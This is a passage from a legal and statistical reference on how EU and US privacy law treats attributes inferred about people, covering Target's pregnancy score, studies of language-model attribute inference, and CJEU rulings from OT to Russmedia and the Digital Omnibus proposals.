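# How privacy law treats inferred personal attributes, and who bears the risk

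## What inferred data is and how its risks are counted

Data-protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people. Its basic rules took shape when organisations mostly learned about people by asking them or by keeping records of what they did. Software can now also predict a person's religion, health, sex or country from data that states none of these. Making such a prediction is called attribute inference, and the result is called inferred data, whether or not it is correct. Lawyers disagree about how far existing rules cover inferred data, and some people face more risk from it than others.

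### A shopper's purchases

The standard example of inferred data comes from Target, an American retail chain. In 2002 its marketers asked a newly hired statistician, Andrew Pole, for a way to identify pregnant customers, because new parents change their shopping habits and a shop that reaches them early may keep them for years. Duhigg (2012) described Pole's method in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*.

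Some Target customers joined its baby registry and gave their due dates, which are disclosed data, meaning information a person states about herself. Target also assigned shoppers an ID number where it could and logged their purchases under it. That purchase log is observed data. By comparing the two, Target's analysts found that women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. They used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score for every regular female shopper in the national database. The score is inferred data because Target derived it by applying patterns from women on the registry to each shopper's purchases, even if she had told Target nothing about a pregnancy.

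The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sorts data the same way in its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), but uses "provided" instead of "disclosed". The boundaries between these categories are unclear. *Questions about the guidelines on the targeting of social media users*, a reply to the Board's consultation, gives the example of a user who states that he is 18 and lives in Barcelona, and then sees advertisements for the University of Barcelona. He supplied both facts, but it is hard to say whether combining them already counts as an inference.

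Most people remember the Target story for a father who complained about baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter and later learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from a Target employee. The company replied that almost all of the reporter's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to say which ones, and KDnuggets' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (2014) also questions the story. There is better evidence for the model itself, because Pole had described it in a talk that was already online. The legal problem exists whether or not the story about the teenager is true.

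How much does a pattern of purchases prove? Suppose that 5% of a shop's female customers are pregnant, and that a certain basket of goods is eight times as common among them as among the others: 40% of pregnant customers buy it, and 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 customers, 100 are pregnant, and 40 of those buy the basket. Of the 1,900 who are not pregnant, 95 buy it too. So 135 customers match the pattern and 40 of them are pregnant, which is about 30%. The same sum in odds is shorter:

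(5 / 95) × 8 = 0.42, and 0.42 / 1.42 ≈ 30%.

The inference is unreliable mainly because the base rate is only 5%. A second basket that was equally strong evidence and independent of the first would raise the probability to 77%. But purchases are seldom independent (people who buy zinc often buy magnesium for the same reason), so each further clue usually adds less than that. A Target employee gave Duhigg the hypothetical case of a 23-year-old with an 87% chance of being pregnant. For the probability to rise from 5% to 87%, her purchases would have to be about 127 times as common among pregnant women as among others. The article gives no error rate for Target's real score.

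Being right about 30% of the customers it flags may be enough for a retailer, since a wasted coupon costs almost nothing. The 135 flagged customers may still object, 40 of them to a correct inference and the other 95 to a false one.

### What language models add

Pole needed the registry because he could only learn the pattern from customers whose due dates he knew. For a long time, inferring an attribute similarly required someone to gather data on a large set of people with known characteristics and train a program on it for that one purpose.

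Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, remove that step because they already contain general knowledge. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an online comment from someone who kept getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The model inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Across 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including income and place of birth, the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times their speed. The researchers set the right answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers and excludes traits that no human could have spotted.

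*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) had better ground truth, since 891 Australian Facebook users had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Given only the advertisements that Facebook had shown these users, a general-purpose model got gender right for about 75% of them and party preference for about 40%, twice what random guessing from population statistics achieved. It did this at 1/223 of the cost of having people do it. The model named the right income bracket for only 9% of users, no better than always naming the most common one.

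Newer systems can also show their evidence. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 86.7% and 84.6% on two benchmarks of users' posts and cited supporting evidence for over 98% of its predictions.

An AI assistant can also reveal sensitive traits of its own user. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had AI assistants answer routine messages about hotels, flights and dinners for fictional users, each with stored records that pointed to one sensitive trait. A second model then tried to guess the trait from only the message and the reply. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five assistants almost never named the trait. Yet in 16% to 25% of cases, at least one of five replies let the second model find it within three guesses. These figures exclude correct guesses the second model would have made anyway. For pregnancy, one of the traits,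 the clues were requests for pasteurised food, non-alcoholic drinks or an aisle seat.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that all this puts inference within reach of people with little technical skill. They also found that, of 1,322 papers on privacy and AI at leading conferences, 5.8% dealt with this kind of inference.

### What data-protection law does

Privacy law applies to personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Data can be personal without including a name. An ID number that can be traced to one shopper counts, and so do details that identify someone only when combined with another source, as the University of Edinburgh's *Personal data* explains to its staff. The law does not cover anonymised data, from which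 nobody can reasonably identify a person.

Whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A controller needs a legal ground for using the data. The GDPR lists six, including the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the controller's own legitimate interests where the person's interests do not outweigh them. The controller must also tell people what it collects and why. People have the right to see their data, correct errors, demand erasure in some circumstances, and object to some uses.

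Stricter rules cover special-category data, which many laws call sensitive data: health, religion, ethnicity, political opinion, sexual orientation and a few others. Under the GDPR, a controller may not use this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age, sex, income and country of residence are not on the list, although much of the research on inference measures them.

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that inference breaks two parts of this scheme. The first is notice and consent, whether the law requires people to opt in or only lets them opt out. Target's customers thought they were revealing that they bought soap and lotion, and they had no notice that they were revealing a pregnancy. The second is the list of sensitive data. A purchase of cotton balls becomes health data only when somebody combines it with purchases of 24 other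 products. If any ordinary data can become sensitive in this way, legislators can hardly draw a line between ordinary and sensitive data.

Solove's point about consent is strong, but it applies less widely than he suggests. He describes the GDPR as an opt-in law, but consent is only one of its six legal grounds for processing data, and a controller that relies on another ground must still provide notice, access and the law's other protections. The EDPB made a similar observation in 2020, that inferring characteristics people have not disclosed undermines their control over their data. But it drew the milder conclusion that uses beyond people's reasonable expectations infringe existing law. The EU's highest court has since ruled on inferred data too. The dispute is therefore more about whether the existing rules, interpreted broadly, can deal with inference than about whether inference makes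 them harder to apply.

### Recall, precision and F1

Any estimate of the risk depends on how often the software is right, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose four of ten shoppers are pregnant, and a model flags three as pregnant, two correctly and one incorrectly.

- Precision is the share of its verdicts that are correct: two of three, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the pregnant shoppers whom it finds: two of four, or 0.50.
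- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.57.

If the model instead flags all ten women, recall rises to 1, precision falls to 0.40, and F1 is still 0.57. But the model now exposes four women and wrongly flags six, where before it exposed two and wrongly flagged one. F1 is therefore a fair summary of a model's skill but a poor measure of the harm it does.

Accuracy alone is also misleading. A model that flags nobody is right about six shoppers in ten but misses everyone it should have flagged. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with employment, where always guessing the most common status in the census gave 57% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.24.

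Unlike recall, precision also depends on the base rate. The basket of goods had a recall of 40% and a precision of 30% when 5% of customers were pregnant. If only 1% were, recall would stay at 40% but precision would drop to about 7%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, make the same point about identifying the owners of anonymous accounts: when few accounts have a match, most guesses will be wrong. In one of their tests, every account had a match. Their software named 251 of 338 people and got 226 right, a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%, at $1 to $4 a profile.

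Many studies report a weighted F1, which averages the scores for each group in proportion to its size. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed the messages in which users described themselves from 1,057 people's ChatGPT histories. An off-the-shelf model then predicted gender from the remaining messages with a weighted F1 of 0.76, against 0.64 for a conventional program they had trained for the task. A weighted F1 can hide a small group that the model never predicts correctly, as it did for users aged 45 and over in this study.

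### Four parts of an unequal burden

Zaman and Garimella distinguish two harms. Exposure happens when software correctly infers something a person has not disclosed, and misattribution happens when it assigns her something false. Low recall can mean either safety or misattribution, depending on the software's task. If a model may decline to label someone, a pregnant shopper it misses is not exposed, but if it must label every user male or female, it records each woman it misses as a man.

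Who is worse off depends on the severity of the harm and access to a remedy, as well as the likelihood of harm. The GDPR refers to risks "of varying likelihood and severity", and the same inference can harm one person much more than another. The EDPB expects considerably greater harm where targeting reaches vulnerable people such as children. Access to a remedy also differs. Mireshghallah and Li note that when the EU forced the social network X to delete data it had processed illegally in 2024, the deletion covered only European users. They add that people who cannot pay for an AI service, many of them in developing countries, depend on free versions with weaker privacy terms. A remedy is also of little use to people who do not know they need one. According to Duhigg, Target began printing lawn mower coupons next to diaper coupons so that pregnant customers would think the selection was random.

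One line can hold all four parts:

B = (1 − r)(p·e + q·m)

B is the burden on a person, or on the average member of a group. The chance of a right inference is p, and the harm it does is e. The chance of a wrong inference is q, and the harm it does is m. The share of the harm that remedies prevent or repair is r. The formula was devised for this reference as a way to keep track of these quantities, and is not a result from the literature. In the table, p and q are based on the basket of goods where possible, and the other values are invented.

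| Customer | p | q | e | m | r | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, and has told everyone she knows | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pregnant teenager hiding it from her parents | 0.40 | 0 | 10 | – | 0 | 4.0 |
| Average customer who is not pregnant | 0 | 0.05 | – | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Had a miscarriage, still buys the supplements, can get off the mailing list | 0 | 0.40 | – | 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

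The same software, with the same recall, assesses both pregnant customers, but one bears ten times the burden of the other. The model is wrong about the last customer, who bears a greater burden than the first.

The formula is crude, and nobody has a unit for e and m. Using a single r treats false and true records alike, although a controller can correct a false record but cannot make a father forget a true one. The formula also leaves out harm to relatives or to a group as a whole. It does separate two questions that discussions of inference tend to run together: whether the law covers inferred data, and who bears the remaining risk. If the law does not cover inferred data, r is close to zero for everybody, apart from whatever companies choose to offer. Who bears the remaining risk depends on all five quantities, which can be very unequal across people even when the law is worded the same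 for everyone.

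## The view that existing law already covers inferences

The simplest reply to Solove is that the GDPR already covers inferred data. On this view, a European shop that copied Target's method would be handling personal data as soon as it calculated a score. The score would also be health data, so the shop would need each customer's explicit consent or another exception. Europe would need better enforcement rather than new law. The argument starts from the GDPR's definition of personal data, and a series of judgments from the EU's highest court has made the argument much stronger since 2022.

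### What makes information personal

The GDPR took the phrase "any information relating to" a person from the 1995 directive it replaced. In 2007 the EU's national privacy regulators published a joint interpretation of that phrase. They counted opinions and forecasts, such as a bank's view that someone is a reliable borrower or an insurer's expectation that a customer will not die soon, as information. They said information did not have to be true or proven, because the law lets people challenge incorrect data and so must apply to it.

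They also had to explain when information "relates to" a person. Their test has three parts, and any one of them is enough:

- Content: the information is about the person, as a blood test is about the patient.
- Purpose: someone uses the information, or probably will, to evaluate the person, treat her in a certain way or influence what she does.
- Result: using the information is likely to affect her rights or interests. The effect can be small, and it is enough that others may treat her differently.

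The value of a house is information about a building when it illustrates local prices, but it relates to the owner when the tax office uses it to calculate her tax. A taxi company that tracks its cars to send the nearest one holds data about cars, but the same records show whether a driver speeds. They can therefore relate to the driver because using them could affect the driver, even if the company never meant to check for speeding.

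Target's score meets every criterion because it is about a shopper, Target calculated it to influence where she shops, and it changed the coupons she received. But the regulators' interpretation does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has been less consistent about assessments of people. It held in YS (2014) that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, but in Nowak (2017) that an examiner's comments were.

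If inferred data is personal data, the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to it. Article 9 is stricter and bans the use of special-category data, but it was long uncertain whether that ban covers data that only suggests a sensitive trait.

### A partner's name

The CJEU answered that question in OT (2022). The applicant, identified only as OT, ran a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and required the Chief Ethics Commission to publish most of the declaration online. OT did not file a declaration. The Commission found him in breach in February 2018, and he sued.

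The law barred the Commission from publishing data about health, sex life or political convictions, but it did not bar publication of a partner's name. If the partner is of the same sex as the official, any reader can infer something about the official's sexual orientation from the name.

The CJEU rejected an argument, based on the wording of Article 9, that the name was still ordinary data. The article covers data "revealing" ethnicity, political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a closer link than a name that reveals something indirectly. The Court acknowledged the difference but gave it no effect, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal". It also reasoned that a narrow reading would weaken protection for the facts that most need it. It was enough that someone could learn the orientation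 by "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", and the Court did not ask whether anyone had done so.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision changed the law. *CJEU issue decision on special category data*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, called it "more a restatement of the existing position" than a seismic shift. Silicon Republic reported that Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called it "groundbreaking". Zanfir-Fortuna was probably closer, because a court that was only restating the law would not have had to explain away a preposition. The disagreement makes little difference to anyone who brings a case today.

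A more practical worry was how far the ruling reached, since OT concerned publication to the whole internet. Two lawyers at Covington suggested on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that a company might escape Article 9 by keeping data internal and forbidding its staff to draw inferences, though they were not certain. They also noted a conflict with the EDPB's guidance on video, which treats footage as special-category data only if someone uses it to deduce sensitive facts. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis told advertisers in *CJEU Warns that Protection for Special Categories of Personal Data also Applies* (2022) that deleting the sensitive fields from a database might not be enough, because the remaining fields could serve as proxies.

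### Websites and medicines

The next case, Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), concerned data that nobody had published. Facebook's owner, Meta, used cookies and embedded buttons to record its users' visits to other companies' websites and apps, and linked those visits to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, ruled against the practice in 2019, and Meta challenged the decision. The German court hearing the challenge asked whether Article 9 applied when a website or app related to a sensitive category, as a political party's site or a gay dating app does.

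The CJEU held that Article 9 applies where the processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed", whether that information is about the user or anyone else. It does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company is trying to obtain it. This greatly weakens Covington's suggestion, because a policy against drawing inferences is mostly evidence of the company's intentions.

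The judgment also limits other arguments that companies are likely to make. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A company may use sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public", but visiting a website does not make the visit public. Pressing a Like button does so only if the user knowingly chose to make the Like visible to everyone. For data outside Article 9, the Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, so Meta could not justify it by its own legitimate interests. This matters for inferences about age or income, which Article 9 does not cover.

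On the facts, the Court said only that visits to such sites could reveal sensitive information "in certain cases", and it left the German court to check whether Meta's data did.

The facts of the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) come closest to Target's. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, including some that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines they wanted. A rival pharmacist sued under Germany's unfair competition law, arguing that the orders contained health data and that the seller had not obtained explicit consent. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), two German courts agreed with the rival before a third referred the case to the CJEU.

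The case was difficult because people buy medicines for others. A man who orders a cream for haemorrhoids may be ordering it for his father. The CJEU held that the order is health data even if the medicine is for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability, and not with absolute certainty". If the order allows conclusions about the father, because it names him or goes to his address, it can be health data about him too. The seller may process the order only with explicit consent or under another exception, such as the one for healthcare under a contract with a health professional.

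The Court gave no figure for how probable an inference must be. The 30% chance of pregnancy associated with the basket of goods is clearly "a certain degree" of probability. But the Court relied on the link between a medicine, its therapeutic uses and a named customer, and unscented lotion has no therapeutic use that points to pregnancy. Extending the Court's reasoning to lotion is plausible, because the test is still whether someone can deduce a health condition from the data, but the Court has not yet done so.

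Taking that step would make it harder to argue that existing law is adequate. Language models like those Staab and colleagues tested can infer personal traits from passing remarks. If data counts as special-category whenever the best available software could deduce a sensitive trait from it, much of what people write or buy would qualify. Most companies would then have to rely on explicit consent, which would be impractical for a corner shop selling lotion.

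Courts could avoid that result by asking what the particular controller can deduce. Target, which has a trained model, would then fall under Article 9, while the corner shop would not. Meta v Bundeskartellamt gives this reading some support, since the CJEU told the German judges to check what Meta's data could actually reveal. The distinction would weaken, however, as the shop gains access to the same software as Target. The CJEU has not settled the point. In 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, reopened the question of how broad the GDPR's definitions should be.

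### A credit score as a decision

In these cases the Court considered the data used to make an inference, but in SCHUFA the CJEU (2023) considered the inference itself. SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks how likely a person is to repay a loan. It places her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

A bank refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the banks made the lending decisions. The privacy regulator for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

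Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for decisions that legislation authorises and for explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. If SCHUFA had succeeded in arguing that it did not make the decision, nobody would have been left to explain the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

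The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court also held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

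Creditworthiness is not on the Article 9 list, so SCHUFA shows that an inference about an ordinary trait can attract strong protection when enough depends on it. But that protection depends on what the recipient does with the inference. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, explained that it was doubtful whether a score was a decision at all, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how banks behave. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's own refusal and whether an exception applied. The ruling would not cover a bank that gave the score modest weight, and it very likely would not cover a shop that used a pregnancy score to choose coupons.

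### State laws that name inferences

Some American states mention inferences explicitly, so courts don't have to decide whether the law covers them. California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include "inferences drawn from any of the information identified" when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics (quoted by Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). In 2022 the state's Attorney General advised that consumers who ask to see their data are entitled to see the inferences too, even those drawn from public information. The company may keep its algorithm secret, but that does not entitle it to withhold the inferences.

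Colorado's rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about traits such as religion or health that a company draws from other personal data. In Dickey's example, a company deduces a person's religion from phone location data showing a visit to a mosque. The company needs that person's consent to use the inference. A narrow exception applies if the company's purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company uses the inference for nothing else, shares it with nobody and deletes it within 24 hours.

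These laws are clearer and narrower than Article 9. In Colorado the location data becomes sensitive when a company uses it to infer a religion. Under the CJEU's reasoning it may be sensitive already, because someone could make that inference. A company can tell whether Colorado's rule applies by looking at what it does with the data, while in Europe it also has to consider what the data might reveal. The American approach therefore gives less protection against a later buyer or a hacker who makes an inference the original company did not.

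### False and unintended inferences

European law covers incorrect inferences as well as correct ones, so it protects people against misattribution as well as exposure. The Court of Justice held in both Meta v Bundeskartellamt and Lindenapotheke that Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the information is accurate. It applied that principle to an outright falsehood in Russmedia, in December 2025.

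In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), such marketplaces must now identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, they must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies.

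Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the claim about the woman's sex life was sensitive data whether or not it was true. Woods is less sure how far the rest of the judgment extends. The Court treated Russmedia as a controller partly because its terms of use let it copy, modify and pass on users' content. Many other websites have similar terms, but it is unclear which of these features a site must have to count as a controller.

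Russmedia also differs from the earlier cases because a stranger made up the claim, and no software deduced it. It confirms that false data can be sensitive but adds little on what counts as a deduction. It may also lead companies to infer more. Woods points out that a marketplace arguably has to scan all its content to find the sensitive part. Since sensitive data includes data that reveals a trait indirectly, a cautious operator would have to run attribute inference on every advertisement to comply.

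Correcting a false inference is harder than bringing it within the law. A customer who is not pregnant can object that Target's score is wrong about her. Target could reply that it gave her only a 30% chance of being pregnant, and that she is among the 70% of customers with that score who are not. The rulings on Article 9 do not resolve that argument, although they make it less important when the controller had no right to calculate the score.

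In principle, existing law also covers unintended inferences. A hotel that receives one of the requests for pasteurised food in Huang and colleagues' tests may only want to serve the right dinner. But if someone could deduce a pregnancy from the request, it is health data under the reasoning in Meta v Bundeskartellamt, whatever the hotel intended, though few hotels are likely to treat it as such.

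### Who enforces the law

The history of the leading cases suggests how much work it takes to turn coverage into protection.

| Case | Who brought the challenge | Earliest event | CJEU ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OT | An official, against an ethics commission | Commission's decision, February 2018 | August 2022 |
| Meta v Bundeskartellamt | Meta, against a competition authority | Authority's decision, February 2019 | July 2023 |
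| SCHUFA | A borrower whose complaint the privacy regulator had rejected | Her complaint, October 2018 | December 2023 |
| Lindenapotheke | A rival pharmacist | Sales on Amazon, from 2017 | October 2024 |
| Russmedia | The woman in the advertisement | Advertisement, August 2018 | December 2025 |

None of these cases began with a privacy regulator taking action against a company, and in SCHUFA the individual was in court against the regulator. Each case took more than four years to produce a ruling. Even then, the CJEU only interprets the law, and the national court still has to decide the dispute. The woman in Russmedia won €7,000 at first instance and then lost on appeal, after which a third court asked the CJEU for guidance. By the time of the SCHUFA hearing, the company said it had already erased the disputed score.

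The CJEU made private enforcement somewhat easier in Lindenapotheke by holding that national law may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches. It also observed that such suits could prevent many infringements. A competitor has a financial reason to sue and can see what a company's order form asks for, but is less likely to know what the company later infers from the answers.

Privacy regulators have punished companies over inferences in other cases. In 2021 Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent, reasoning that merely using Grindr indicates a person's sexual orientation. In a British case closer to Target's, the catalogue retailer Easylife treated certain purchases as signs of a medical condition. If a customer bought a jar opener, for example, Easylife inferred that she might have arthritis and telephoned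 to sell her joint patches. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Easylife £1.35 million for profiling 145,400 customers this way without their consent. It later agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000, which is about £1.72 per customer, none of which went to the customers themselves.

Easylife's customers had a relationship with the company. Dickey argues in the IAPP article that privacy rights work badly for people who have none, such as someone a company learns about through a friend's profile, because the company may not know whom to notify. This overstates the gap in what European law covers, since the CJEU has held repeatedly that Article 9 protects "any other natural person" as well as the user. The GDPR also requires controllers to inform people whose data they obtained elsewhere. But it exempts them when informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort,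 and a person who never hears of an inference is unlikely to challenge it.

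## The view that protection of inferred data should be narrower

Some critics of the CJEU's rulings agree that European law now covers most inferred data, but they object to that breadth. They argue that companies cannot comply with strict rules that apply to almost all data, and that a special category serves no purpose if it includes nearly everything. Since November 2025, the EU has been debating whether to narrow the GDPR in response.

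### A bookshop under Article 9

The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* argues for narrower protection using everyday shops as examples. The Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, points out that an online bookshop's orders could reveal its customers' politics, and that an order for gluten-free food could reveal something about a customer's health, even if neither shop is interested in that information. A shop can rely on its contract with the customer to process ordinary data, but Article 9 has no general exception for contracts. On a broad reading of Article 9, the grocer would therefore need the customer's explicit consent to sell gluten-free food.

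Whenever the CJEU reads Article 9 more broadly, it also expands other EU rules that use the article's list of special categories. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using special-category data to target advertisements, and a separate law does the same for political advertising. The duty under Russmedia to check advertisements also depends on the list.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that overly broad definitions use up limited compliance budgets on data that poses no threat to anyone. It wants the strict rules to depend on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm".

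The bookshop and grocer examples are hypothetical, so they are weak evidence that compliance is already impossible. They are better evidence that the law is uncertain, because after Lindenapotheke a lawyer could not safely promise the grocer that Article 9 does not apply.

### The "law of everything"

A wider version of the complaint, named after Purtova's *The law of everything* (2018), concerns the whole GDPR. Purtova argued that data was becoming more likely to meet every part of the definition of personal data. Sensors turn more of the world into information. Better software makes it easier to work out whom the information is about, so a file that is anonymous today may become personal later even if nobody changes it. As "smart" surroundings react to the people in them, almost any information comes to relate to someone through its purpose or result.

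Purtova gives the example of a city that measures rainfall on a street of bars to predict fights and decide when to send police. The city is then using the readings to influence the people on that street. If it can also identify those people, for instance from their phones, the readings are arguably personal data.

Purtova feared that people would ignore a law with such heavy duties and such a wide reach because it would be impossible to obey. But she welcomed the broad definition for the time being and did not want a narrower one. She proposed that in future all data processing should trigger some protection, with duties that could be scaled up or down.

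Critics of the GDPR now use Purtova's phrase to argue for a different remedy. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, blames regulators for having "interpreted the GDPR into a 'law of everything'", and wants data to count as personal only if the organisation holding it can realistically identify someone, not whenever anybody anywhere could. A guess about an unnamed person's politics might then fall outside the law altogether, whereas Purtova's remedy would keep it within the law, with lighter or heavier duties depending on the danger.

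A reply to Purtova, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023), argues that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. That seems legally right, since rainfall readings that a farmer uses to water a field still relate only to the field. On identifiability, though, later evidence favours Purtova, because Lermen and colleagues' software identified the owners of anonymous accounts for a few dollars each.

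### The leaked draft

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, took up both complaints in its Digital Omnibus. A draft leaked in the second week of November 2025. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*, from the Austrian privacy group noyb, sets the draft's wording beside the existing law.

Under the draft, most of Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a listed trait "in relation to a specific data subject". Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection. The accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them, excluded traits that someone could infer only through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". This wording was close to the CJEU's in OT, but to opposite effect. The recital also excluded information that did not concern a specific person "with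 certainty", which contradicted Lindenapotheke.

Under the narrower rule, Article 9 of the GDPR would no longer have applied to the bookshop or the grocer. It also would not have applied to a European retailer that scored customers for pregnancy, as Target did, because such a score is a deduction and never certain.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, left out this change. It kept the leaked draft's new definition of personal data, which depends on who holds the data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used by that entity".

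This did little to help the shops in the Institute's examples. A bookshop that delivers parcels knows its customers' names and addresses, so its orders would remain personal data under any definition. The Commission had dropped the amendment that would have solved the bookshop's problem and kept one that helps companies that hold data about people they cannot name.

### EDPS v SRB

The Commission based the new definition on a CJEU judgment of September 2025, EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank to comment on its handling of the case. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. Data that can be linked to a person only with separately stored information is called pseudonymised. Several commenters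 complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies use data, agreed with them, and the SRB went to court.

The CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying the people it relates to. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data falls on the organisation that collects it, and that organisation knows who they are. The SRB's duty to inform them therefore did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

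Under the judgment, if the recipient passes the data to someone who may reasonably be able to identify people, for instance by cross-checking it with other data, the data counts as personal for that transfer and for whatever the next recipient does with it. The Commission's text provided that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The European Law Institute, which supports putting the judgment into legislation, concluded that the Commission had gone further than the Court on this point. The Institute's version would keep pseudonymised data subject to the law for security and onward transfers.

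The difference matters for inferences because companies trade them. Under the Commission's text, a company that could not identify people might sell profiles to one that could, and have no data protection duties to those people when making the sale.

### An advertiser guesses a vote

Suppose an advertising company holds a woman's browsing history under an advertising ID, a number that distinguishes her device from others. The company does not know her name. It infers from the news sites and campaign pages she visits that she probably votes Green, and it sells that prediction to advertisers.

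At present the ID very likely makes this personal data, since the GDPR's definition mentions online identifiers and one of its recitals mentions "singling out". The prediction is about a political opinion, so Article 9 also applies. The table compares the company's duties now with those under each proposed change taken separately. The last column covers the case where the company has no realistic means of identifying her.

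| Duty | Current GDPR | Leaked change to Article 9 | Published definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground for the profile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell her about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let her see it, correct it and object to it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Get explicit consent or meet another Article 9 exception | Yes | No | No |
| Keep the prediction out of ad targeting on online platforms | Yes | No | No |

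Both changes are open to interpretation. If the company wrote "Green voter" in her profile, a court might decide that the label directly revealed her politics, although the recital's requirement of certainty makes that less likely. The published proposal kept online identifiers in the definition, so a court might hold that the ID alone still identified her. The separate EU rule on cookies would also still require consent to read most information from her device. That consent covers the collection of her browsing history but gives her no right to see or challenge what the company infers from it.

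Similar cases have occurred. According to noyb, the Austrian postal service used location and other data to infer which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for that party's mailings. It was eventually fined €16 million. The new definition would not have helped the postal service, because it had the addresses, but the leaked change to Article 9 would have removed the special protection for the political views it inferred. In another case noyb describes, Meta argued that Article 9 covered only political views users had typed into their profiles. The courts rejected this argument, but the leaked draft would have made it law.

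### Replies to the workability problem

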